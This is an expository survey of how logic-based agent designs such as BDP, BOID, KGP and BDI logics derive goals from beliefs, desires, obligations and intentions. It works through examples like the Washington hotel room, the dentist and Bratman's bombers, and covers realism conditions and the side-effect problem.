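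Some wishes pass the test separately but not together. Thomason's hiker, now wet, would like to change into dry clothes, but would also like to avoid the extra two hours of walking it would take to go home for them. One group of candidates has the hiker walk home and change, and the other has the hiker carry on in wet clothes. BDP gives no reason to prefer either. Thomason thinks a logic of this kind should only make the options clear, and leaves the choice to a comparison of their drawbacks.

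In their later paper, Wassel and Thomason call two desires practically incompatible if no plan satisfies both. Their example is a computer scientist who is invited to speak at a conference that clashes with a family reunion. The invitation gives her a provisional goal, and she discovers the clash when she compares plans. The reunion has extra priority because she already intends to attend it, but they suppose that her professional advancement matters more to her, so she goes to the conference.

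BDP requires an agent to know enough to be certain that a plan will work. Thomason gives the example of an agent that wants to put block *a* on block *b*, and knows that *a* is on the table but not how the other blocks are arranged. Something may be on top of *b*, so no plan is certain to work, and the agent ends up with no candidate. A person in this position would look to see whether *b* was clear. Thomason suggests additions such as actions that gather information, reasoning with probabilities, or trying something and checking whether it worked, but BDP as he presents it has none of these.

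Another difficulty is that the test accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole. Suppose the customer who knows nothing about the café's stock would also like the window open, and can open it. None of the customer's beliefs rules out having decaf. If a candidate has to include every wish that the agent's beliefs don't rule out, every candidate will include decaf and fail, even one whose plan would open the window. The agent needs some way to drop the wish for decaf and try again, as the traveller does by cutting stops from the itinerary.

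A true belief of the wrong kind can also defeat the test. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether block *b* is on block *a*, and wishes that it weren't. The agent knows that it can't move a block with another on top, so it believes that if its next step is to move *a* to the table, then *b* is not on *a* now. When it adds the step "move *a* to the table", "*b* is not on *a* now" follows from its beliefs and its plan, so the agent has adopted an action in order to affect where *b* was before it acted.

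Thomason could rule this out by banning beliefs of that form, but he considers that ad hoc, since the belief is true. He thinks the problem is that the belief is not causal. Moving *a* would be evidence that nothing was on top of it, but wouldn't clear it. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree over the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. The customer in the café could make the same mistake by reasoning that anyone who succeeds in ordering decaf must be in a place that serves it. So an agent that tests its goals by planning also has to know which of its beliefs describe what its actions cause.

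### Beliefs about now and desires about later

Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, look for a general condition that beliefs and desires should meet, whatever mechanism combines them. They begin with simple conflicts about selling a car. They allow two extensions if an agent has reason to believe both that the car will be sold and that it won't, or if it has a desire for each outcome. But if the agent believes that the car will be sold and desires that it not be, the belief overrides the desire.

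They contrast this with someone who believes that a fence is white and desires it to be green. This desire isn't wishful, because the owner can paint the fence. The belief and the desire seem to conflict only if we leave out the times. The belief is about the fence's colour now, and the desire is about its colour later.

Attaching times to beliefs and desires is not enough to make a goal realistic. Like the fence's owner, the umbrella's owner has a belief about now and a desire about later, but waiting is still a bad plan. The fence's owner is better off only because they can do something to fulfil their desire.

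The owner probably believes that the fence will still be white next week, since fences don't change colour by themselves. This belief contradicts a desire for it to be green next week, but an agent that dropped every desire that contradicted such a belief would never paint the fence. The owner really believes that the fence will stay white unless someone paints it. Only a belief that the fence will be white next week whatever the owner does should block the goal.

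The hiker's belief "if it rains, I'll get wet" is ambiguous in the same way. If there is a hut nearby, the belief may only be a prediction about what will happen if the hiker keeps walking, which is no reason to give up on staying dry. The example works because we assume that the hiker has no shelter. Broersen and colleagues set these complications aside by using letters in place of concrete statements in their further examples and treating every conflict as real. A designer who wants to use their condition first has to check that a conflict is real, by separating what the agent can change from what it can't.

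### Realism as a condition on finished extensions

Their condition, which they call a priori realism, compares what an agent concludes with and without its desires. A rule counts as applied in an extension if the extension contains both its condition and its conclusion. To test an extension:

1. List the desire rules that the agent applied in it.
2. Keep some of these desire rules, or none, together with all the belief rules, and let the agent reason again.
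3. Check that the agent can now reach an extension in which every belief rule it applies is one that it also applied in the original.

The original extension is realistic if it passes for every choice in step 2. The test therefore allows a desire to lead the agent to apply additional belief rules, but not to stop it from applying one. The hiker's {rain, not wet} fails because the desire to stay dry stops the hiker from applying the rule that rain makes them wet.

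Broersen and colleagues then ask about four rules that are harder to judge. The agent believes *p* and desires *q*. If *p*, it desires *r*, and if *q*, it believes not *r*. Is it realistic to desire *q*, or *r*? To make this concrete, suppose someone has these rules:

1. Belief rule: Saturday will be sunny (*p*).
2. Desire rule: she visits her mother on Saturday (*q*).
3. Desire rule: if Saturday is sunny, she spends it at the beach (*r*).
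4. Belief rule: if she visits her mother, she does not spend the day at the beach (not *r*).

She might reach any of three conclusions.

| Conclusions | Desire rules applied | Belief rules applied | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny, beach | 3 | 1 | yes |
| sunny, visit, no beach | 2 | 1 and 4 | yes |
| sunny, visit, beach | 2 and 3 | 1 | no |

If she only goes to the beach, removing that desire leaves her with the belief that it will be sunny, which she had anyway. If she only visits her mother, that desire leads her to apply rule 4 and believe that she won't be at the beach, which is fine because the condition allows desires to add beliefs. But suppose she concludes that she will do both. If we remove only her desire for the beach, she applies rule 4 and concludes that she won't be there. She didn't apply that rule when she had both desires, so her desire for the beach has displaced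 a belief. Either desire is realistic by itself, but she can't act on both.

An agent that checked each desire only when applying it could miss this. Suppose she considers the beach first. She has not yet concluded that she will visit her mother, so rule 4 doesn't apply, and she adds "beach". She then adds the visit, since no belief rule contradicts it. Rule 4 would now give "no beach", but "beach" is already among her conclusions. Putting belief rules first doesn't help, because rule 4 depends on a visit that only a desire can supply. Broersen and colleagues apply their condition to the finished extension, so it catches the mistake regardless of the order in which she reasons.

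The condition doesn't determine which of the two she should choose. To choose, she needs some ranking of her desires. Broersen and colleagues distinguish types of agent by how each type ranks desires, obligations and intentions.

A priori realism also leaves room for unfounded beliefs. It protects the beliefs an agent would have had anyway, but it doesn't stop a desire from adding new ones. The customer who concludes that the café has decaf merely from wanting some meets the condition. Without the wish, the customer applies no belief rules, so the wish can't displace any. BDP does stop desires from adding unfounded beliefs, but only for an agent that can describe what its actions do.

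In another of Broersen and colleagues' examples, someone believes she will be at work all Saturday, desires to be at the beach, and believes that if she is at the beach she is not at work. The condition forbids her to conclude that she will be at the beach and not at work, because that would displace her belief that she will be at work. Surprisingly, it allows her to conclude that she will be in both places. Without the desire, she would never have applied the rule that being at the beach excludes being at work, so ignoring the rule removes no conclusion she would otherwise have drawn. Broersen and colleagues accept this result and say that the desire need not be unrealistic. But it's hard to see how she could make being at the beach a goal unless she first gave up her belief that she will be at work.

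### Using desires only to compare decisions

Both kinds of test let the agent draw conclusions from its desires and then discard some of those conclusions. Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, avoid this by never letting a desire add to what the agent expects. They separate what the agent decides from what the world determines. The agent uses only its belief rules to predict the consequences of each decision, then uses its desire rules to compare the decisions. A desire is unreached if the expected consequences include its condition but not its conclusion. The agent prefers decisions that leave fewer or less important desires unreached.

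On this approach, the customer with no beliefs about the café's stock expects no decaf whether they order it or not. The desire for decaf is unreached either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and they never conclude that decaf is available. It also no longer prevents them from acting on other desires. If they want the window open too, they can open it, because that satisfies one desire without affecting the other.

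Beliefs can still keep a desire from becoming a goal, even if the agent could easily satisfy it. In one of Dastani and van der Torre's examples, someone wants a dog. If she has a dog, she also wants a garden for it, and that desire matters more to her than the desire for a dog. She knows that she has no garden and can't get one. If she buys a dog, her desire for a garden will go unsatisfied. If she doesn't, only her weaker desire for a dog will, because she wants a garden only if she has a dog. Her belief about the garden therefore leads her to decide against the dog, but only because of what she wants.

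The drawback of this approach is that the agent no longer derives a goal before deciding what to do. Dastani and van der Torre define goals so that an agent choosing in this way acts as if it were achieving as many of them as it can. Such goals are enough to predict the agent's choices, but they are less useful to an agent that has too many possible decisions to compare and needs a goal to decide where to start looking.

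### When goals decide between beliefs

All of these designs keep desires from influencing beliefs. Boella and colleagues make an exception only for choosing between beliefs that the evidence supports equally well, so on their account a goal never generates a belief.

One example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy reduces unemployment, that higher government spending also reduces it, and that falling unemployment will get him re-elected. Then someone he trusts convinces him that a liberal policy will not lead to his re-election. He now has to give up either the belief that the policy reduces unemployment or the belief that falling unemployment will get him re-elected, and he has no evidence about which one is wrong.

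Suppose someone believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, and would love this to be true. Boella and colleagues say that keeping the belief for this reason would be wishful thinking, because believing it doesn't make it any more likely. They suggest that the person should instead compare what he would do, and what would happen, with the belief and without it.

| | Falling unemployment does win elections | It doesn't |
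|---|---|---|
| He believes that it does, and raises spending | re-elected | not re-elected |
| He believes that it doesn't, and does nothing | not re-elected | not re-elected |

If a politician cares only about re-election, he can't do worse by believing that falling unemployment wins elections, and may do better. So he should keep that belief and give up the one about liberal policy.

This kind of argument is valid only if the politician's beliefs have no effect on which column he is in. Boella and colleagues compare it with a well-known fallacy about nuclear weapons, which says a country should disarm because weapons are a waste of money if there is no nuclear war, and everyone will die with or without them if there is one. This reasoning fails because disarming could make war more or less likely, but the politician's private opinion about voters presumably doesn't change how they vote.

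The formal part of Boella and colleagues' paper fits this argument less well. They define several rules for choosing between sets of beliefs. Under Wald's criterion, the agent chooses the beliefs with the best worst outcome. Under "wishful thinking", it chooses the beliefs with the best possible outcome. A politician who cares only about re-election and follows wishful thinking would choose the belief that falling unemployment wins elections, which is the choice their informal argument defends. By their calculation, Wald's criterion leads to the opposite choice.

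The two parts conflict because the calculation ranks trying for re-election and failing below never trying. In the informal argument, a failed attempt leaves him no worse off. If he would also rather not raise spending, then a failed attempt clearly does leave him worse off, and he can no longer say that one belief is at least as good in every case. Whether it is reasonable to let a goal select a belief therefore depends on how bad the consequences of acting on a false belief would be.

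Thomason is more cautious about a similar case. An agent has some reason to believe that block *a* is on block *c* and some reason to believe that block *b* is, but only one can be there. It wants *c* clear, and it could plan to move either block. He thinks it would be wrong to choose between such plans by how much the agent would gain from each, because the more attractive plan might rest on the false belief. An agent whose desires also conflict should settle on the most plausible beliefs before looking for the best plan. If a failed attempt would do no harm and change nothing, the agent can pick a plan arbitrarily and try the other if it fails. The politician can't do this, because he may not get a second election.

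He could, however, raise spending without believing that it will work, just as someone can buy a lottery ticket without believing that it will win. Boella and colleagues assume that the agent must settle on one set of beliefs before it plans, because considering every set would take too long. An agent with more time could leave the question about voters open and compare the two courses of action directly. The politician's desire for office would then affect what he did about unemployment but not what he believed about it.

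## How the BOID architecture derives goals

An agent that never lets a desire override a belief may still have conflicting motives. Thomason's logic provided no reason for his wet hiker to prefer walking home for dry clothes to carrying on. A priori realism did not determine whether the woman with a free Saturday should visit her mother or go to the beach. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) proposed a design that settles such conflicts by ranking the agent's rules. They had in mind an agent that faces more demands than it can meet, and whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow.

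In BOID, every step from an observation to a goal applies a rule that someone has written down, labelled and ranked, which makes the origin of goals unusually explicit. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) presents the procedure in the form described here.

### The rules and the procedure

A BOID agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override. It also has four sets of default rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and a priority function that gives each rule a number. Beliefs are less secure than observations because belief rules only describe what normally holds.

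Each of the four sets works as a component that takes everything the agent has concluded so far as input and may add to it. The condition of a desire rule can therefore be a belief, and that of a belief rule can be something the agent wants.

The agent can apply the rule "if *a*, then *b*" to a set of conclusions if

- *a* follows from the set,
- *b* does not already follow from it, and
- the negation of *b* does not follow from it.

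It then works through these steps:

1. Start with a single set that contains only the observations.
2. Find all the rules that apply to the set, and keep those with the highest number.
3. If only one rule is left, add its conclusion to the set. If several rules tie, make a copy of the set for each of them, and add one rule's conclusion to each copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every set until no rule applies to any of them.

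The final sets are the agent's extensions. If every rule has a different number, there is only one extension. The 2001 version is similar, but applies the rule with the lowest number first.

After each new conclusion, the agent rechecks all its rules, including those whose conditions were not met before. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, an obligation to go and help your neighbours may lead to a further obligation to tell them you are coming. If belief rules have the highest numbers, the agent works out what it expects to follow from each new goal before it takes on another.

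### A room in Washington

Dastani and van der Torre's main example is an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. It ought to take a cheap room, but it would like to stay close to the conference site, and it believes that no room is both cheap and close. It has five rules:

| Priority | Kind of rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | belief | it goes to Washington and takes a cheap room | it does not stay close to the site |
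| 4 | belief | it goes to Washington and stays close to the site | it does not take a cheap room |
| 3 | intention | none | it goes to Washington |
| 2 | obligation | it goes to Washington | it takes a cheap room |
| 1 | desire | it goes to Washington | it stays close to the site |

These numbers follow Dastani and van der Torre's explanation of the example. The numbers printed beside their rules put the desire ahead of the obligation, which would produce a different agent from the one they describe.

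The agent has made no observations, so it starts with an empty set. Four of the rules apply only if the agent is going to Washington. That leaves only the intention rule, so the agent adds "goes to Washington". The obligation rule and the desire rule now both apply. The obligation has the higher number, so the agent adds "takes a cheap room".

At this point the desire rule still applies, since nothing in the set says that the room isn't close to the site. But the first belief rule now applies too, and it has a higher number. The agent adds "does not stay close to the site", which contradicts the desire rule's conclusion, and no further rule applies. The extension is

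{goes to Washington, cheap room, not close}.

Dastani and van der Torre call this agent social, because its obligations come before its desires. If the obligation and desire rules swap numbers, the agent becomes selfish. It adds "stays close to the site" first, then uses the second belief rule to conclude that its room won't be cheap. Its extension is

{goes to Washington, close, not cheap}.

Now suppose both rules have priority 2. Once the agent concludes that it is going to Washington, the rules tie, so the agent makes two copies of its set. It adds the cheap room to one and the close room to the other, then applies the belief rules to complete each copy as before. The agent ends up with both extensions and still has to choose between them.

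Rules from the same component can tie as well. In another of their examples, an agent intends to smoke, but also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas, and believes it is in one. If the more specific intention has the higher number, the agent doesn't smoke. If the two intentions tie, the agent has one extension in which it smokes and one in which it doesn't.

### From an extension to a set of goals

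An extension contains both what the agent expects and what it means to bring about. In the social agent's extension, the cheap room fulfils an obligation, while "not close" is only a prediction about where cheap rooms are. In the 2002 paper that gave the ice cream example, BOID's designers label each conclusion with the component that produced it. The agent then removes every conclusion that came from a belief rule, because those conclusions only describe the world, and keeps the rest as its goals.

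| Agent | Labelled extension | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Social | goes to Washington (intention), cheap room (obligation), not close (belief) | go to Washington, take a cheap room |
| Selfish | goes to Washington (intention), close (desire), not cheap (belief) | go to Washington, stay close to the site |

So the social agent does not aim to stay far from the conference, and the selfish agent does not aim to spend more. Whether an agent should ever treat the consequences it expects as goals is a separate dispute.

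In BOID, a belief can trigger a desire rule or prevent the agent from applying one, but the belief's own content never becomes a goal. An agent with only belief rules would therefore have no goals, however many conclusions it drew. The designers chose this restriction, so it is not evidence that beliefs cannot motivate. BOID would apply a desire rule that expressed one of Korsgaard's possible norms in the same way as any other desire rule.

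The labels record only the last rule the agent used. Thomason's café customer wants decaf and believes that having decaf implies that the café serves it. Pandžić and colleagues point out that, with these two rules, BOID produces an extension that contains both "has decaf" and "decaf is available". The second conclusion gets a belief label, so it isn't a goal, but the agent has no basis for it except its wish, and the label doesn't show this. Pandžić and colleagues trace the problem to BOID's use of the same kind of rule for beliefs and desires, which ignores their different directions of fit.

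The removal step can also remove too much. Suppose the agent bound for Washington has gone to this conference every year and has a belief rule that it will go again. The agent applies this rule before its intention rule, so it first concludes that it will go. Under the definition of applicability above, the intention rule then doesn't apply, because its conclusion is already in the set. "Goes to Washington" has a belief label, so the agent removes it and is left with the goal of taking a cheap room in Washington but no goal of getting there. Removal is right for things that will happen whatever the agent does, such as the sunrise, but the trip depends on the agent's choice. A designer therefore has to keep predictions about the agent's own choices out of its belief rules.

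### Types of agent

The social and selfish agents would also behave differently in situations unrelated to conferences, so BOID's designers classify agents by which component's rules come first. The simplest types, called primitive types, are defined by the order of only two components. A social agent ranks all its obligation rules above all its desire rules, a selfish agent does the opposite, and a stable agent ranks its intentions above its desires. With four components, there are 4 × 3 = 12 primitive types.

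A complete type ranks all four components, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possibilities. The designers name each one by listing the components' initials in order, so that BOID is the name of one type as well as of the whole design. An agent is realistic if its beliefs come first, so that a belief wins when it conflicts with a desire. Six of the complete types are realistic:

| Type | Obligation or desire first? | Intention or desire first? | Intention or obligation first? |
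|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | obligation (social) | intention (stable) | intention |
| BOID | obligation (social) | intention (stable) | obligation |
| BODI | obligation (social) | desire | obligation |
| BIDO | desire (selfish) | intention (stable) | intention |
| BDIO | desire (selfish) | desire | intention |
| BDOI | desire (selfish) | desire | obligation |

The three social types all take the cheap room in Washington, and the three selfish types all take the close one. The position of intentions makes no difference in this example, because the other rules don't apply until the agent intends to go. The position does matter when an agent intends to go to the cinema and then finds that it ought to visit its mother. A BIOD agent goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders its intention, while a BOID agent visits its mother.

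The order in which motives arise can also affect which goals the agent adopts. In the 2001 design, the extension that the agent selects provides its prior intentions for the next round. Suppose a BOID agent has nothing planned for Friday and would like to see a film. On Monday it makes this a goal, so by Wednesday it is an intention. If an obligation to visit its mother on Friday arises on Wednesday, the agent keeps its plan to see the film, although it would have chosen the visit if the obligation had arisen on Monday. Broersen and colleagues accept this kind of result because intentions are meant to make an agent's behaviour stable.

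An agent need not have a complete type. Dastani and van der Torre describe a man who ought to settle a debt, wants a holiday and intends to go to a conference, but can afford only one. The first time, he pays the debt. When he is in debt again, he chooses the conference, and he goes on holiday only because the conference is cancelled and his mother offers to pay what he owes. He ranks his desires last, but has no fixed preference between his obligations and his intentions. There are 19 realistic types if we count partial rankings like his.

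Ranking whole components is crude, since a strictly social agent would give up something it badly wanted to meet a trivial obligation. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing a component into parts, so that serious obligations rank above desires and minor obligations rank below them.

The numbers still need a justification, however finely a designer divides the components. Pandžić and colleagues give the example of an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. If the rule about helping has a higher number than the rule about promises, the agent helps. But nothing in the agent represents the reason for this ranking, that a life matters more than a lunch appointment. The agent also couldn't discover that the ranking was wrong, because none of its rules has a conclusion about priorities.

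### Agents whose desires override their beliefs

In 12 of the 24 complete agent types, desires come before beliefs. Broersen and colleagues show how one of these agents would handle Thomason's long vacation example. The agent has two belief rules (it can't get time off, and without time off it won't take a vacation) and one desire rule (it takes a vacation).

A realistic agent concludes that it has no time off and will take no vacation, so the desire rule never applies. An agent that puts desires first begins with "takes a vacation". It then adds "no time off", since this doesn't contradict the vacation directly. But it can't apply the rule that would take it from "no time off" to "no vacation", because the vacation is already in the set. The result is

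{vacation, no time off}.

The agent still believes that it can't get time off. Its desire overrides only the conclusion that it therefore won't have a vacation. Once the agent removes its beliefs from the extension, the vacation remains as a goal, and the agent may start booking hotels.

The same thing happens in Washington if both the obligation and the desire come before the beliefs. The agent concludes that its room will be cheap, then that it will be close to the site, and by then neither belief rule applies. Its goal is then to find a cheap room near the conference, although it has reason to believe that there isn't one.

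Observations still limit what an unrealistic agent can conclude. If it had observed that every room near the site was taken, it could not have concluded that it would stay in one. It might occasionally do better than a realistic agent, because a belief rule only describes what is normal. If one cheap room near the site was free, the unrealistic agent might find it, while a realistic one would not look. But it is better for the agent to check its beliefs. Broersen and colleagues suggest settling conflicts between beliefs by making an observation, and a realistic agent that was unsure of its beliefs about hotels could ring a few before giving up.

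### Choosing between extensions

Ties have the advantage of letting the agent compare whole outcomes before it decides. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example about Al, who has promised incompatible favours to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to help Bob, he ought to tell him so. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him could ruin Al's reputation. An agent that looked only at the two conflicting promises would miss this, because the duty to tell Bob arises only once Al has decided against helping him. An agent that completes both extensions first can take the duty into account. An agent whose rules all have different numbers can't do this, because its ranking settles the conflict before it has worked out the consequences.

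The 2001 design adds a component that selects one extension. Broersen and colleagues list several ways it might do so, such as choosing at random or choosing the extension with the most beliefs, the most desires, or the most overlap with the others. They say all of these have drawbacks, but that the agent has to choose something.

In the Washington example, the two extensions contain the same number of beliefs and overlap with each other equally, so neither test distinguishes them. Counting desires would select the extension with the room close to the site, but this is another way of making the agent selfish. How best to select an extension was one of the questions Broersen and colleagues left for further research.

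Ties also increase the amount of computation. If an agent faces ten unrelated conflicts, each between two rules of equal priority, it produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions. Even ties between rules that don't conflict add to the work. Given ten such rules with equal priority, the agent adds their conclusions in every possible order. It reaches only one extension, but halfway through it must track 252 sets, one for each way of choosing five conclusions from ten. Dastani and van der Torre note that in practice an agent would calculate only as many extensions as its resources allow. It might then never consider the best one.

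KGP (knowledge, goals and plan), another logic-based design, handles ties more cautiously. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) describes one set of rules for generating candidate goals and another for deciding which take priority. In its example, an agent has finished work and is away from home, so one rule generates the goal of returning home within six units of time. The agent's battery is also low, so another rule generates the goal of recharging within two. The agent can't do both at once, and recharging is more urgent.

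The agent's decision depends on how strictly it defines a conflict. If two goals conflict only when no schedule can fit both, the agent adopts both, since it can recharge first and then go home. If they conflict whenever some schedule would make them clash, it adopts only the goal of recharging.

If the agent also has to replace a part within four units of time, and this is as urgent as recharging, neither goal takes priority over the other under the stricter definition. BOID would produce an extension for each goal and then select one. A KGP agent adopts neither and continues with its existing goals and plans. This avoids an arbitrary choice and may be sensible for an agent in the middle of something useful. But if the agent had no plans, it would still have none after this step, while its battery ran down.

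KGP's priority rules can also have conditions about the state of the world, so a change in the agent's beliefs can change which of two motives takes priority. In BOID, beliefs can rule out a motive or trigger a new one, but the ranking stays fixed. The basic KGP model has no separate component for obligations, but a later extension added one. When a belief shows that an intended action is no longer possible, Kakas and colleagues give the belief priority over the intention, as in a realistic BOID agent, and the KGP agent replans if it has time.

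### How well the examples support the design

Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype of BOID in Prolog and tried it on a set of short examples. They distinguish 15 kinds of conflict, one for each combination of the four components, and give an example of each. Four of these are conflicts within a single component, such as when an obligation to be honest clashes with an obligation to be polite. The other 11 involve two or more components.

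The prototype came in two versions. The first gives each rule its own number and so produces a single extension. The second, which only approximates the full procedure, ranks just the components. It tries the rules within a component in the order the programmer wrote them and can go back to try a different order.

This was a test of whether the program gave the answers its designers expected, using rules they had written themselves. The program was a prototype, not a deployed system, and the 2001 paper gives no measurements of how it performs with large numbers of rules. Broersen and colleagues say that a standard expert-system tool could do the same job, in which case BOID would be a guide for engineers on grouping their rules and choosing priorities.

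One of Broersen and colleagues' worked examples also shows how much depends on how a designer writes the belief rules. In this earlier version of the conference trip, a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent ought not to spend too much, so it would now have to take a cheap hotel, but it wants a better one. They report that a selfish agent ends up with the expensive flight and the better hotel, and they list no conclusion about the budget.

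By their own definition, however, the agent should also apply its obligation rule, because nothing it has concluded contradicts "doesn't spend too much". Its belief rules let it infer the choice of hotel from keeping to the budget, but they don't let it infer overspending from the better hotel. So it should end up with an expensive flight, a better hotel and the goal of not spending too much, a combination that is impossible according to its own beliefs.

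The Washington example avoids this problem because it states the same belief twice, once in each direction. Without the second belief rule, the selfish agent would choose a room close to the site, and no rule would then stop it from also choosing a cheap one. It would still count as realistic by type, since its remaining belief rule would come before all its other rules. But it would look for a cheap room near the conference, just like the agent that put its obligation and desire before its beliefs.

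## Whether the believed consequences of a goal are goals too

A BOID agent that takes a cheap room in Washington expects to stay far from the conference but doesn't aim to. An agent built differently might reason like this:

1. The agent has the goal *a*.
2. The agent believes that *a* brings *b* with it.
3. So *b* is also one of its goals.

The standard counterexample is a visit to the dentist. A patient wants a filling and believes that it will hurt, but she doesn't want to be in pain. If the believed consequences of a goal were goals too, pain would be one of her goals, and she would have a reason to refuse an anaesthetic.

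In other cases the inference looks harmless. If someone wants to go to Madrid and believes that Madrid is in Spain, it seems natural to say that she has the goal of going to Spain. She might check whether she needs a Spanish visa, for example.

Bratman's 1987 book compares two bomber pilots. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children to demoralise the enemy. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but Terror Bomber has to work out how to cause them. He would also reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. Strategic Bomber has no such reason to keep the children there, since his mission would succeed just as well if the school were empty.

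On Bratman's view, Strategic Bomber can consider the deaths and decide to go ahead without intending them. Bratman accepts that the bomber should compare whole outcomes, including the deaths, but denies that choosing an outcome means intending every part of it. We can still blame the bomber for knowingly causing the deaths, even if he wasn't aiming at them.

The distinction between a goal and its believed consequences matters for an artificial agent because a goal directs what the agent does next. If an agent adopted every harm it foresaw as a goal, it would have a reason to stop anyone from preventing that harm.

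### Restricting what an intention carries with it

The inference is hard to avoid in Cohen and Levesque's logic because an agent can prefer only worlds that it believes possible, which is also why an agent in this logic "desires" the sunrise. The patient believes that fillings always hurt, so a filling brings pain in every world she believes possible. She gets her filling in all the worlds she prefers, so she is in pain in all of them too. In this logic, that means she prefers to be in pain at some point.

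Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, nevertheless claim to show how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. They do so by requiring more of an intention than preference. According to Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, an agent intends something, in a slightly simplified version of the definition, if it

- prefers that the thing eventually come about and believes that it is not the case now,
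- will keep this goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can, and
- believes that it can achieve it by its own action.

Suppose the patient later learns that some fillings don't hurt. She still wants her filling, but pain is no longer part of every outcome she prefers. So she has dropped the goal of being in pain before being in pain and without concluding that she never will be. This violates the second condition, so she never intended the pain.

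Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if the agent's belief lapses at some point. A patient who always believes that fillings hurt will keep the goal of being in pain for as long as she keeps the goal of having the filling, and so she will intend both. Likewise, Strategic Bomber would intend the children's deaths if he were always certain of them, but might not if he had a moment of doubt, even though such doubt has little to do with what he is trying to achieve.

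The first condition has a similar oddity. It rules out intending to be in pain for a patient who arrives with a toothache, because she already believes that she is in pain, but not for a patient who arrives feeling fine.

In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, each world is a tree of possible futures, and the branches include the agent's choices. For every world that the agent believes possible, there must be a goal world that keeps some or all of its branches. This ensures that the agent believes it can achieve its goals. But there may also be goal worlds that don't match any world the agent believes possible. The patient might have two goal worlds:

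| Goal world | Filling | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a world she believes possible | yes | yes |
| Not part of any world she believes possible | yes | no |

An agent has something as a goal only if it is true in all the agent's goal worlds. The patient therefore has the goal of a filling but not the goal of pain, however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. She doesn't have the goal of a painless filling either, which is the correct result because she believes she can't get one. The same holds for intentions, so she can intend to get a filling without intending the pain.

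It is strange to include a world that the patient considers impossible, but it may make sense because she would be perfectly satisfied if the filling turned out not to hurt after all.

This logic allows the patient to want a filling without wanting pain, but it also allows the traveller to have the goal of going to Madrid without the goal of going to Spain. A goal does carry over through an implication if the implication is also a goal, so a designer could add the goal "if I am in Madrid, I am in Spain", and the goal of being in Spain would follow. But it is odd to call a fact of geography a goal, and the logic has no rule for choosing which beliefs to treat this way.

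An agent in this system also has the logical consequences of its goals as goals. It even intends every logical truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this as a problem that their logic shares with most others based on possible worlds.

Their solution has another drawback. Bratman thought it irrational to intend something while believing that you won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that you will. In another 1991 paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff say that their logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of this asymmetry.

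Meyer and colleagues also describe a logic by Su and colleagues that blocks the inference. In this logic, an agent that prefers two things together need not prefer each of them. The patient can therefore prefer "a filling and pain" without preferring pain, but this also means that someone could prefer a filling and a polish without preferring a filling.

### Components that don't return their input

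Broersen and colleagues look for a solution in how an agent's components handle information. They use input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed. A rule in this logic is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning "given the input *a*, output *x*". In ordinary logic *a* always follows from *a*, but here a component need not return its input. A designer who wants it to adds the identity rule, under which (*a*, *a*) holds for every *a*.

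Suppose the patient has the desire rule (toothache, filling) and the belief rule (filling, pain). She observes that she has a toothache. Her components then pass information to each other:

1. The desire component receives "toothache" and outputs "filling".
2. The belief component receives "filling". With the identity rule, it outputs both "filling" and "pain".
3. The desire component receives "pain". With the identity rule, it would output "pain" as a desire. Without it, "pain" goes no further, because no desire rule leads to it.

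Broersen and colleagues therefore accept the identity rule for the belief component and reject it for the other three. It makes sense for an agent to believe what it observes, but not to desire or be obliged to bring about everything it believes. For example, if the desire component had the identity rule, the patient would desire the toothache she came to have treated.

At step 2, the belief component outputs "filling", although so far the patient only desires one. Its output must therefore include what she expects to be true if she gets what she wants, not just what she believes is true now.

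Rejecting the identity rule also keeps "Spain" out of the traveller's desires, since her belief about Madrid's location works like the patient's belief about fillings. But the input/output logics that Broersen and colleagues discuss let a component output whatever follows logically from its other outputs. A designer could therefore make it part of the meaning of "in Madrid" that anyone there is in Spain. This would give the traveller the desire to be in Spain without giving the patient a desire for pain.

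That is a reasonable way to separate the two cases, but the classification depends heavily on how the designer describes a goal. If Strategic Bomber's goal is to destroy the factory, he only believes that the school will be destroyed as a result. If his goal is to destroy everything within 200 metres of the factory, and the description places the school within that distance, destroying the school is part of the goal.

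### Rules that convert beliefs into goals

Another approach accepts the inference and tries to limit the damage. Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, followed BOID's design but used defeasible logic, in which evidence to the contrary can defeat a rule. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, credit Governatori and Rotolo with a mechanism for converting one attitude into another. In its simplest form, it says:

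> If the agent has attitude Y towards *a*, and has the belief rule "if *a*, then *b*", then it has attitude Y towards *b*.

In the traveller example, Y stands for having a goal, *a* for going to Madrid and *b* for going to Spain. The traveller has the goal of going to Madrid and the belief rule "if I go to Madrid, I go to Spain", so she also has the goal of going to Spain. Goals never convert into beliefs, so the mechanism doesn't introduce wishful thinking.

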